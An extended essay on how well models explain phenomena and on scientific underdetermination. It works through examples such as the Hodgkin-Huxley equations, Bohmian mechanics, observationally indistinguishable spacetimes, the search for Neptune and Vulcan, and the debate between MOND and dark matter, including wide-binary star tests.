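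They then calculated how a free axon would behave, without adjusting the constants to fit the impulse. To find the speed of the impulse, they guessed a value and worked out the voltage step by step. If the guess was too low or too high, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, and only the right speed brought it back to rest. This gave 18.8 metres per second, 11 per cent below the 21.2 measured in the same axon. The equations also gave the right general form for the spike and for the short period afterwards when the axon cannot fire again.

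Even so, Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively imagined. In that mechanism, potassium can cross only where four charged particles are all in position, which would explain the fourth power in their potassium equation. But they had chosen the fourth power partly for convenience. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. They expected that equations of a very different form would have predicted the impulse about as well.

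They had also seen one of their own mechanisms fit some of the data but fail. Their earlier idea was that a negatively charged carrier moved sodium through the membrane. This agreed reasonably well with how the early sodium current varied with voltage. But given how slowly the current developed, it also implied a large outward current before the inward one, and the experiments showed no sign of that.

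### Describing and explaining the impulse

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver uses this warning to distinguish models that describe a phenomenon from models that explain it. He compares the equations to Ptolemy's planetary models, which give the planets' positions without showing what moves them. In his view, an explanation has to describe the real parts of a mechanism and how they work together. A "how-possibly" model shows only how the parts might produce the result. Craver adds that an equation by itself, such as the one relating a pendulum's length and period, does not specify which variables are causes.

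Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that the model deliberately leaves out molecular detail to explain the behaviour of a whole cell as the combined result of many small events. Levy also points to the sentence after the warning, where Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that they did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, in response to voltage, are sufficient to explain the phenomena they had calculated.

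Woodward's test supports Levy's view of the impulse itself. The equations rest on experiments that set the voltage from outside, and they can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed the voltage, the temperature or the amount of sodium. They do this much better than Ptolemy's circles, which give no prediction of what would happen if someone moved the Sun. But the equations do not explain why the permeability changes, and nobody could have used them to work out which molecules a drug should act on or what a mutation would do. Craver's complaint, which he directs mainly at the equations for *n*, *m* and *h*, applies here. He also accepts that what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes, apart from the equations, was a partial explanation.

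### What later work on ion channels confirmed

Biologists now know that the ions pass through *channels*, proteins that form pores in the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley never used the word, but they reasoned that something charged must move inside the membrane when the voltage changes, and that this movement should produce its own current, no more than a few per cent of the largest sodium current. *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023) reports that physiologists first recorded such currents in 1973, and that in the squid axon they were about 2 per cent of the sodium current.

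The powers in the equations also turned out to have a counterpart in the structure of the channels. A typical potassium channel has four subunits, and a sodium channel has four similar sections, three of which mainly control its opening. Craver calls the match fortuitous. That seems right about the exact numbers, since Hodgkin and Huxley could have used five or six, but too harsh about the general idea. The conductance rose with a delay but fell without one, as one would expect if several parts must all move to open a path and any one of them can close it.

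They also estimated the charge that has to move. The sodium conductance grew 2.7-fold for every 4 millivolts. If only a single electron's charge moved, the same growth would take about 25 millivolts, so they inferred about six charges. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022), in *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, give modern estimates of 12 to 16 and note that six was only a minimum, because the method treats the charge as moving in a single step, when it actually moves in several.

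Hodgkin and Huxley pictured negative particles moving inwards when the axon fires. In real channels, positively charged segments of the protein move outwards. Both movements produce the same current, so Hodgkin and Huxley could not have told from clamp records which was right. Biologists learned the answer by working out the structure of the proteins.

Experiments showed that one part of the mechanism was wrong. The variable *h* represented a separate particle that shut off the sodium current and had its own response to voltage. In the 1970s Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla treated the inside of squid axons with pronase, an enzyme that largely stops the shutting-off. If a separate charged particle were responsible, its small current should have disappeared too, but the slow part of the current that they had suspected of coming from it remained. Catacuzzeno and colleagues report that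 the shutting-off depends on voltage only because it follows the opening of the channel. Armstrong and Bezanilla proposed that a piece of the protein swings into the open pore and blocks it, like a ball on a chain.

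## Different theories with the same predictions

Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla could choose between two accounts of how the sodium current shuts off because the accounts implied different results in axons treated with pronase. When rival theories make the same predictions about every possible observation and experiment, evidence may never show which is true. This problem is the strongest form of *underdetermination*.

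Weaker forms of underdetermination are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. We know this person did not buy six oranges, but we can't tell without looking in the bag whether it holds one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

Science has many cases in which rival theories fit the same observations only for a time. Around 1600 astronomers had to choose between Copernicus's system and Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Norton (2021), in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, explains that they could not choose by observing the relative positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, because the two systems differ only in which body is at rest. Newton's physics later settled the question in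 Copernicus's favor. The Sun is about 333,000 times as massive as the Earth, so their mutual attraction accelerates the Earth about 333,000 times as much as the Sun.

Underdetermination is permanent if no evidence could ever decide. Some philosophers have argued that all of science is in this position:

1. Every theory has empirically equivalent rivals.
2. Evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally.
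3. Therefore, nobody is justified in believing one of them rather than its rivals.

The conclusion also requires that only evidence, and not a consideration such as simplicity, can justify the choice. Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Claims of Science*, recommends asking of any underdetermination claim which theories are the rivals, what standard a responsible choice must meet, and in what circumstances nobody could meet it.

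### Newton's undetectable velocity

Newton believed that bodies move through an absolute space and that the universe as a whole is at rest in it. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that his theory works equally well if the whole universe is drifting. Suppose that everything has an extra constant velocity *u*. A body that would have been at position *x* at time *t* is then at *x* + *ut*, and the separation of any two bodies is

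(*x*₁ + *ut*) − (*x*₂ + *ut*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂

Because the drift gives every body the same constant velocity, it changes neither their relative positions nor their accelerations. Newton's laws of gravitation and motion depend only on these and on the bodies' masses, so the planets and tides behave exactly as before. Each value of *u* gives a different theory, and no observation of moving bodies favours one over another.

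Van Fraassen used the example to support constructive empiricism, the view that accepting a theory means believing only what it implies about observable things. But another response is to drop only the claim about absolute velocity. Someone who wrongly believed that *u* is zero would still be right about gravity, masses and orbits. The example therefore shows only that a model's accuracy is no evidence for a part that could take any value without changing the predictions. That part is irrelevant to the predictions, just as birth-control pills are irrelevant to why John Jones did not become pregnant.

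We may not always be able to remove the idle part so cleanly. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* warn that there is no general guarantee that we can find a formulation that keeps what the rivals share and drops the rest.

### Particles with and without positions

In standard quantum mechanics a particle usually has no definite position until someone measures it. Its wave function, ψ, gives only probabilities, and the chance of finding the particle near a given point is proportional to |ψ|². In 1952 David Bohm published a theory in which every particle always has a position and the wave guides its motion:

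velocity = (ħ/*m*) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

Here *m* is the particle's mass, ∇ψ is the rate at which the wave function changes from place to place, and Im means the imaginary part of a complex number. If a large collection of particles starts out distributed according to |ψ|², this rule keeps it that way. Bohm's theory then gives the same probabilities as the standard one, but nothing in it happens by chance, and the probabilities only reflect our ignorance of where each particle started.

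Standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's theory are not quite equivalent. Norton (2003) notes in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that a measurement collapses the wave function in the standard theory but not in Bohm's, so the part that the standard theory discards could in principle have some effect. Bohm compared the probability of observing such an effect to that of a kettle freezing on a fire. Norton thinks this is not completely reassuring, because the same comparison once seemed to rule out any observable difference between thermodynamics and the theory that heat is molecular motion. Physicists found such differences by looking at other systems.

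Bohm's theory also has rivals of the same kind, which give particles different paths but the same distribution. Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025) point out in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* that one can get such rivals by adding to the flow of particles any extra flow that carries as much into each region as out of it. In an undisturbed hydrogen atom in its lowest state, for example, Bohm's rule implies that the electron stands still. A different rule could make it circle the nucleus without altering the distribution, because the distribution is the same in every direction.

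The same group had reported in *Nature* an experiment that they regarded as a challenge to Bohm's theory. They used light in a tiny cavity, where it behaves like particles with mass, and sent it along a channel towards a step in potential energy. Beyond the step a second channel ran beside the first, and particles crossed between the two at a known rate, *J*. Slow particles have more time to cross, so over a short distance *x* the fraction in the second channel is about

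(*Jx*/*v*)²

which gives the speed, *v*. When the particles had enough energy to pass the step, *v* agreed with Bohm's velocity. When they had too little, the wave died away beyond the step. Bohm's velocity there was close to zero, but *v* was still thousands of kilometres per second.

The abstract of *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, by Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), reads in full: "No, it does not." They note that the experimenters calculated *v* from the fractions in the two channels, and Bohm's theory predicts the same fractions as standard quantum mechanics. In their view, *v* beyond the step measures the difference in how quickly two parts of the wave die away, and has little to do with how fast anything travels. They also argue that the true Bohmian velocity is not zero, because light leaks out of the cavity. They roughly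 estimate it at 30 kilometres per second, consistent with a separate measurement by the experimenters.

Klaers and colleagues accept that Bohm's theory gives the right fractions but dispute his guiding rule, which they call an additional postulate. They constructed another Bohmian theory in which particles beyond the step move in both directions at speeds compatible with *v*. It gives the same distribution of particles as Bohm's theory. The experiment therefore counts against Bohm's rule only if *v* is still a speed where the wave dies away, and the data do not establish that. Physicists can rely on the probabilities in either case, but they cannot tell from their accuracy whether the electron in a hydrogen atom is standing still, is circling, or has no definite position.

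### Universes that no observer could tell apart

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows many differently shaped universes, or *spacetimes*. An observer can have evidence only from events in their past, meaning those whose signals have had time to reach them. In 1977 the philosopher David Malament called one spacetime observationally indistinguishable from another if the past of every event in the first has an exact copy somewhere in the second. He conjectured that nearly every spacetime has such a counterpart with a different overall shape.

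Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, illustrates the idea with an ant on an infinite flat sheet of paper. The ant can see only the 10,000 square feet around it. Wherever it stands, it would see the same thing if the paper were rolled into a cylinder a mile around.

Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved the conjecture. The proof starts with any spacetime, A, and a series of events whose pasts together cover all of it. Manchak makes infinitely many copies of A and assigns one of these events to every other copy. In each of those copies, he cuts slits outside the past of its event and uses them to join it to the copies on either side, like wormholes. Because the cuts leave the chosen pasts intact, the resulting chain, B, contains everything that any observer anywhere in A could ever see, yet it differs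 from A.

The proof fails only for spacetimes with an event from which everything is visible, and these allow a kind of time travel. Cutting and joining do not change the geometry of any small region, so any law that holds locally in A also holds in B. Manchak (2025) stresses in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* that even the combined records of every possible observer in A would not rule out B. An observer in B, however, might come across a wormhole and so be able to rule out A.

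In *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, Linford (2026) applies such results to the question of whether the universe began. He argues that a beginning requires every path to have a finite past and all observers to agree on which direction the past is. A later theorem of Manchak's implies that any spacetime meeting the second condition is indistinguishable from one that does not. That other spacetime still contains an exact copy of our own past, including the Big Bang, but we cannot establish that the rest of the universe shares this past.

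Critics object that the chains are artificial. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) notes that Manchak's construction introduces infinitely many holes into spacetime. Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, propose a further condition for a physically reasonable spacetime, which the chains do not meet. Manchak replies that the chains need not be realistic, because they are meant to show that observations alone cannot determine the shape of the universe. Adding a condition on the whole universe excludes the chains, but no observation could justify such a condition.

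Norton objects that A and B are not rival theories, since both are solutions of general relativity. He adds that nobody has ever seen a wormhole of this kind, which is some reason to expect none, but he finds it hard to say what justifies this expectation. Quantum theory gives a radioactive atom a probability of 0.999 of decaying within ten half-lives, whereas general relativity gives no probabilities for different universes. The rule that things will go on as they always have is not enough on its own, because observers in a universe that will one day collapse would have the same long record of time continuing for another millisecond, right up to the end.

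The ant therefore faces a problem of extrapolation. Its flat map is accurate wherever it goes, but it can infer the shape of the whole sheet only by making a further assumption.

### Whether the rivals are really different theories

In his 2003 paper, Norton sorted the known pairs of equivalent theories into three kinds, named after pearls:

| Kind | Origin | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The history of science | Newton's mechanics with different states of rest; Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an undetectable ether |
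| Cultured | Philosophers, using credible theories | Indistinguishable spacetimes; curved space, and flat space with a force that distorts every ruler |
| Artificial | Philosophers, using incredible theories | Ordinary geology, and a world created in 4004 BC with its fossils already in place |

Only the artificial pairs can be produced for every theory. The philosopher André Kukla's method is to replace a theory with the claim that its observable consequences are true but the rest of it is false. Norton objects that we must use the original theory to work out such a rival's predictions, and then reject that theory without evidence. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks these rivals raise only the old doubt that a demon might be deceiving us, which applies to beliefs about rocks and trees as much as to science.

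For the other kinds, Norton argues that an easy proof that two theories agree on everything observable is a reason to suspect that they are really one theory. Such a proof needs a manageable description of what each theory implies. That description will normally use the theory's central terms, so a short proof has to translate one theory's terms into the other's, which works only if the two have much the same structure. If one theory has an extra element, such as Lorentz's ether, the other makes the same predictions without it, so that element may well represent nothing physical.

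Norton's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few examples that every theory has equivalent rivals. But it covers only pairs of theories that someone has proved equivalent, and Norton says it does not show that the two must be one theory. Lorentz kept believing in his ether long after 1905. Bohm's particle positions are not needed for calculating probabilities, but his supporters value them as an account of what is there between measurements. Norton takes no side on whether they are right to do so.

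John Earman, who takes underdetermination more seriously, has suggested that only a lack of imagination keeps philosophers from finding more examples. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of science are not persuaded, because the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher replies, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious".

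### Whether equal predictions mean equal support

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin criticized both premises in 1991. They argued that theories may not stay equivalent, because scientists develop new instruments and rely on other assumptions to derive predictions. For example, nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels at a fixed speed through an ether. If the ether was at rest in absolute space, experiments with light could reveal the Earth's absolute velocity, which mechanical experiments could not. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887 and did not find one, but Newton's mechanics had not guaranteed that result.

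One reply is to compare whole systems of theories, including all the assumptions used to derive predictions. Another is that a theory may always have some rival that makes the same predictions, even if the rival changes over time.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. One reason is that a claim's consequences don't always support it. If someone claims that reading scripture causes puberty in boys, it follows that boys who read scripture regularly will reach puberty, and they do, but this doesn't support the claim. Evidence can also support a claim without being a consequence of it. One black crow supports the prediction that the next crow will be black, although neither crow's color follows from the other's.

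A theory can also gain support through a more general one. Epicycles can match Kepler's ellipse for Mars, but the ellipse follows, very nearly, from Newton's theory of gravitation. The return of Halley's comet in 1758 supported Newton's theory, so it also supported the ellipse but not the epicycles, even though the orbit of Mars implies nothing about comets.

Probability theory shows how far this argument goes. If *E* is the evidence, two theories compare as follows:

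P(T₁ given *E*)/P(T₂ given *E*) = [P(*E* given T₁)/P(*E* given T₂)] × P(T₁)/P(T₂)

If both theories make the evidence equally probable, the fraction in brackets is 1, and the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. The comet favours the ellipse because it is more probable if the ellipse is right. But if someone built the epicycles into a complete rival to Newton's physics that gave every observation the same probability, the odds would depend entirely on how plausible the two systems were beforehand. Norton would say that the ellipse is better supported even then, just as ordinary geology is better supported than creation in 4004 BC, because nothing in the fossils favours that date over 8008 BC or any other date.

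Scientists who know only that a model is accurate cannot use this defence, because it relies on the model's connections to other well-supported theories. They have no evidence for preferring the model to an equally accurate rival, so for them the premise that equivalent theories have equal support is close to true.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Stanford accepts that there is no good general argument that theories have equivalent rivals, but in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he argues that science faces a different problem that does not depend on them. A rival poses this problem even if future evidence could rule it out, so long as the evidence available now supports it about as well. The usual response is to compare the known theories and accept the best, which works only if the true theory is among them. Stanford argues that it often has not been, because scientists have repeatedly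 failed to think of the theory that later replaced theirs. John Stuart Mill had already suspected in the nineteenth century that, besides two hypotheses that fit the facts, there were "probably a thousand more which are equally possible".

Stanford's evidence is historical. Mechanics went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to Einstein, and at each stage the evidence for the accepted theory also supported successors that nobody had yet imagined. For example, according to special relativity, a clock moving at 30 kilometres per second, the speed of the Earth in its orbit, runs slow by only 5 parts in a billion. Newton could not have detected so small an effect, so nothing he could measure would have counted against relativity.

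Stanford studies nineteenth-century theories of heredity in most detail. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. On this view the parent's body causes the child's. Biologists now hold that both bodies develop from the same inherited material, which is their common cause. The resemblance between parents and children fits either theory. Stanford argues that Darwin never conceived of a common cause, rather than considering and rejecting it.

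Stanford concludes that today's theories probably have well-supported alternatives too. Kitcher's demand for an actual rival has less force against this argument, because Darwin's contemporaries could have asked for one and received no answer.

Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, argues that rivals which merely fit the existing data are no threat. We can always produce one for any accepted theory, he argues, but there is no reason to think that the evidence supports it equally well. This is a good answer to theories patched to fit the data, but Stanford's examples are theories that scientists later accepted on their merits.

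Other critics, including Michael Devitt, reply that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. This is plausible, but it is hard to measure how much better scientists have become at thinking of alternatives. Stanford himself says the historical record is fallible evidence.

Norton objects that unconceived alternatives show at most that today's best theory may not be the one the evidence supports best, not that evidence could never determine which theory is best. He adds that mature sciences last. Euclid's geometry and Newton's mechanics still suffice for nearly all purposes, and chemists still use the elements identified in the nineteenth century. But Newton's mechanics has lasted as a method of calculation that is accurate within a certain range, which Stanford can accept. The chemical elements are better evidence against him, because chemists have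 kept the entities as well as the predictions.

Stanford's argument applies most strongly to a model that has beaten every known competitor on accuracy, because the comparison leaves out theories that nobody has thought of. Some experiments avoid part of this problem by ruling out many alternatives at once. In a randomized trial, only the treatment differs systematically between the two groups, so a large difference in outcomes counts against every theory on which the treatment has no effect, including unknown ones. The difference does not show how the treatment works.

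## Small misfits: a missing object or a wrong law

The 8-arcminute error in Kepler's model of Mars showed that some part of the model was wrong, but not whether it was the circle or the fixed equant. Most failed predictions leave a similar doubt, because a theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions. If a law and two assumptions imply a result that doesn't occur, we can deduce only that at least one of the three is false.

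The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954), which first appeared in 1906. A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, he wrote, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". His example was an experiment by Léon Foucault. Newton had held that light consists of particles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light is slower in water, and many physicists thought this had disproved the claim that light consists of particles. Duhem answered that it showed only that something in Newton's whole theory was wrong, and that theory included assumptions about how water acts on the particles. Physicists who cared enough could have changed those assumptions and kept the particles. Light does come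 in particles, though they differ from the ones Newton proposed.

Duhem confined this argument to physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge, and held that people can keep any belief, no matter what they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Duhem thought that scientists could usually use "good sense" to decide when to give up a hypothesis. Astronomers had already faced this decision twice with Newton's law of gravitation. Both times they looked for an unseen planet that would explain the misfit, and they found one only the first time.

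### Uranus and Mercury

In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables of the motion of Uranus, then the outermost known planet. By the mid-1840s the planet was about 2 arcminutes from its predicted position. The prediction relied on Newton's law, but also on old observations, the masses of Jupiter and Saturn, and the assumption that no other large body was near. *Game of Orbits* (2018) lists some explanations astronomers considered, including a collision with a comet and a failure of Newton's law so far from the Sun.

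Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law of gravitation and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune from Berlin. It was within 1 degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted and within 10 degrees of an earlier prediction by Adams, according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024).

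Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction correctly but got its orbit wrong. His planet was on average 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and had about 36 times the Earth's mass. Neptune's true figures are 30 and 17. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) notes that Le Verrier and Adams both started from the Titius–Bode law. This numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun breaks down at Neptune. But Le Verrier's orbit was so eccentric that it brought his planet closer to the Sun in the 1840s, and the planet's extra mass made up for most of the remaining error in distance.

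Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves round the Sun. Measured from the Earth, it advances by about 5,600 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). About 5,025 of these come from the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, and another 532 come from the pull of the other planets. Le Verrier reported in 1859 that 38 arcseconds were left over. Simon Newcomb's better calculation in 1882 raised this to 43, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*.

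A heavier Venus would have removed the misfit, but Le Verrier saw that its mass would have to rise by more than a tenth, which would also have disturbed the Earth's orbit. He instead proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit or, according to *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016), at least a belt of smaller bodies. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan, and several observers reported seeing it. Others looked for it during the solar eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908, but no credible evidence ever turned up, according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014). One reported sighting led to an estimate of a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, but *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass to explain the misfit, and would then have been visible since antiquity.

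### Why the size of the misfit did not help

The size of a misfit doesn't show whether the cause is a missing object or a slightly wrong law, because a missing object can cause a misfit of any size, depending on its mass and distance. The known planets contribute 532 arcseconds per century to Mercury's advance, of which Venus causes about 277 and Mars only 2.5. An unknown planet could easily have caused the unexplained 43.

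The error from a wrong law also depends on where astronomers look. General relativity, which replaced Newton's law in 1915, makes the perihelion of Uranus advance by only about 0.002 arcseconds per century, so Newton's law was good enough for finding Neptune. In one pair of collapsed stars that orbit each other every eight hours, the same effect is about 4 degrees a year.

A changed law could also fit the 43 arcseconds exactly. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, the perihelion advances by about πδ radians on each orbit. For Hall's δ this is 0.104 arcseconds, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43. The mass of a hypothetical planet and the power of the distance can each be adjusted to match a single number, so matching it is no evidence for either explanation.

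Astronomers could decide between these explanations because each had other consequences. Neptune was visible in a telescope, but Vulcan was not. Under Hall's law, the nearest point of the Moon's orbit would also have moved by an extra 139 arcseconds per century. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out early in the twentieth century.

General relativity gives the advance on each orbit as

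6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the planet's average distance from the Sun and *e* its eccentricity. Astronomers already knew all of these. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century, with nothing left to adjust. The theory also predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers measured in 1919. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the contrast between Neptune and Vulcan to show that Duhem's good sense is little help. That seems right about 1859, when a sensible astronomer who had just seen Neptune found would have bet on Vulcan. By 1915 the choice no longer depended much on good sense.

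### One constant for every galaxy

Astronomers face the same choice with galaxies, and they still disagree about it. Most of a spiral galaxy's visible matter lies towards its centre. Newton's law implies that gas at a large distance *r* from the centre orbits at a speed of √(*GM*/*r*), where *M* is the mass of the visible matter, so the speed should fall with distance. Measured speeds instead stay nearly constant far beyond the visible edge. Most astronomers explain this with *dark matter*, which would surround each galaxy in a large halo and act on ordinary matter almost entirely through gravity.

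In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. His *modified Newtonian dynamics*, or MOND, adds one new constant, an acceleration *a*₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The Sun's pull on the Earth is about 50 million times stronger than this, and there the law is practically Newton's. Where the Newtonian acceleration *g* from visible matter is far below *a*₀, the actual acceleration is √(*a*₀*g*). For a circular orbit the acceleration is *V*²/*r*, and *g* is *GM*/*r*², so

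*V*²/*r* = √(*a*₀*GM*)/*r*, which gives *V*⁴ = *a*₀*GM*

The distance cancels, so the speed stops falling. A formula for the range in between has to join the two extremes smoothly, and the theory does not fix it. A common choice is

actual acceleration = *g* × [½ + √(¼ + *a*₀/*g*)]

For a galaxy with 60 billion solar masses of stars and gas, treated as if they were all at the centre, the speeds are:

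| Distance from centre (light-years) | Newton, visible matter only | MOND | Mass that Newton's law needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 92 km/s | 188 km/s | 4.2 times the visible mass |
| 200,000 | 65 km/s | 182 km/s | 7.9 times |
| 400,000 | 46 km/s | 179 km/s | 15 times |

Milgrom built flat rotation curves into the law, so they are not evidence for it. But the law also implies that a galaxy with 16 times the mass of another rotates twice as fast, a relation astronomers first measured in 2000. Desmond (2025), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics*, reports that the measured mass is proportional to rotation speed raised to a power between 3.5 and 4, close to the predicted 4. The law also gives the whole rotation curves of many galaxies from their visible matter, with the same *a*₀ for all of them.

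In a sample of 147 galaxies with 2,696 measurements, the actual acceleration closely follows the visible matter. The remaining scatter is about 8 per cent after adjusting each galaxy's distance, tilt and ratio of mass to light within the measurement uncertainties, and about 21 per cent without these adjustments.

Dark matter also fits rotation curves, but less impressively. Astronomers usually adjust at least two parameters for each galaxy's halo, so a good fit to one curve is weak evidence. It is also not obvious why the halo should follow the visible matter so closely. If visible mass were proportional to halo mass, the power in the mass–speed relation would be 3, which is lower than observed.

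Supporters of dark matter expect simulations of galaxy formation to produce the pattern. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) says that the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM) can account for the special acceleration. The astronomer Stacy McGaugh, who favours MOND, replies in *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (Triton Station, 2026) that no dark matter model explains the pattern naturally and that better simulations won't change this. Desmond thinks something like the pattern arises in ΛCDM but doubts it would have all the observed properties.

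### Where MOND fails

MOND does not do as well in galaxy clusters, where it reduces the missing mass but does not remove it. *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters* (Combes, 2026) reports that a 1988 analysis of the Coma cluster could do without dark matter only by making *a*₀ three times larger. Supporters can suppose that clusters contain undetected ordinary matter, but Desmond points out that MOND gives too much gravity in some places, where unseen matter would need negative mass.

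The Bullet Cluster consists of two galaxy clusters that have passed through each other. The collision slowed their hot gas, which makes up most of the ordinary matter, while the galaxies went on ahead. Astronomers can map the total mass from how it bends light from more distant galaxies, and the mass is mostly where the clusters' galaxies are. Dark matter would end up there because it, like the galaxies, would pass through without slowing. Combes maintains that the Bullet Cluster is no worse a problem for MOND than any other cluster, though even on this view some mass is still missing. *A New Study into Dark Matter in the Bullet Cluster* (Williams 2026) reports on a study led from Bonn that disputes the usual interpretation.

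The cosmic microwave background, the light left over from the early universe, is a harder test. In the hot early gas, gravity pulled matter together while the pressure of light pushed it apart, and the resulting waves left slightly warmer and cooler patches of particular sizes. Dark matter would respond to gravity but not to the pressure of light, which would change how much the temperature varies at each patch size. ΛCDM matches the measurements with about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter.

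MOND by itself makes no prediction here because it is not a theory of the whole universe. Desmond says that relativistic theories containing MOND can reproduce the background and the growth of cosmic structure. *Merging Galaxy Clusters and the Search for New Physics of Dark Matter* (2026) says that such theories fail to match both at once. The best-known of them, published in 2021, fits the background, but it adds a field that behaves much like dark matter in the early universe. *The relevance of the cosmic microwave background for cosmology* (2026) objects that researchers adjusted the standard model's parameters while processing the same data.

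Standard versions of MOND also conflict with measurements in the solar system. In MOND, unlike in Newton's theory, the pull of the whole Galaxy affects how bodies within the solar system move. These versions predict a distortion of Saturn's orbit of about 35 units, but radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft gave 3 ± 3, consistent with the zero predicted by Newton's theory. A formula that switches more sharply between the two extremes would remove the conflict, but the galaxy data require a gradual switch. Desmond puts the disagreement at about nine standard deviations.

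Dark matter's main weakness is that no laboratory has detected it. Vulcan was never found either, but apart from false sightings the only evidence for it was Mercury's orbit, whereas the evidence for dark matter comes from galaxies, clusters and the microwave background. MOND is better than Hall's law because its one constant fits many galaxies whose measurements Milgrom had not seen, but like Hall's law it gives wrong results elsewhere. On the whole the evidence favours dark matter, though the regularity in galaxies has no agreed explanation. MOND's formula could accurately summarise how galaxies turn out even if it is not a law of gravity.

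### Wide binary stars

Dark matter and MOND are not empirically equivalent, and observations of pairs of stars in very wide orbits should distinguish them. Two stars like the Sun attract each other with an acceleration of *a*₀ when they are about 10,000 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun. Any dark matter within such an orbit would have less than a ten-thousandth of the stars' mass, according to *Probing the nature of gravity in the low-acceleration limit* (2025), so it could hardly change their motion. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) reports that MOND, allowing for the pull of the Galaxy, predicts gravity between the stars 1.35 to 1.40 times as strong as Newton's law does. Their relative speed would then be about 18 per cent higher.

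For the two Suns, the increase is about 75 metres per second on a speed of about 420. Most measurements come from Gaia, a European space telescope that tracked the positions of more than a billion stars. It measured motion across the sky well but motion towards or away from us poorly. Two stars that are only passing each other may look like a pair, and an unseen third star may add to the speed. Desmond notes that almost any such contamination would look like the effect of MOND.

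Different groups have reached opposite conclusions from the same Gaia catalogue. In 2023 Kyu-Hyun Chae found gravity 1.43 ± 0.06 times as strong as Newton's, but in 2024 Indranil Banik and colleagues rejected a standard version of MOND at 16 standard deviations. The 2024 result may be less decisive than it sounds because, as Desmond points out, even the best Newtonian model did not fit those data well. *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) still finds the extra gravity after adopting a critic's model of hidden third stars.

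Researchers then turned to smaller samples with accurate speeds in all three dimensions. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026), by Chae and others, reports gravity about 1.6 times as strong as Newton's law predicts, based on 36 pairs of stars. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026), by Saad and Ting, reanalyses the same pairs and finds exactly Newton's value. When Saad and Ting calculated the stars' separations Chae's way, they got 1.56, and they concluded that the anomaly came from Chae's method.

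Chae, Park and Yoon (2026), in *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, attributed the difference to Saad and Ting's computer code. Gaia measures the stars' separation on the sky to about 0.1 per cent, but the code allowed errors often as large as the separation. With errors of 1 or 5 per cent, the same code gave results much nearer to Chae's. If this explanation is right, the Newtonian result for these 36 pairs is weak evidence.

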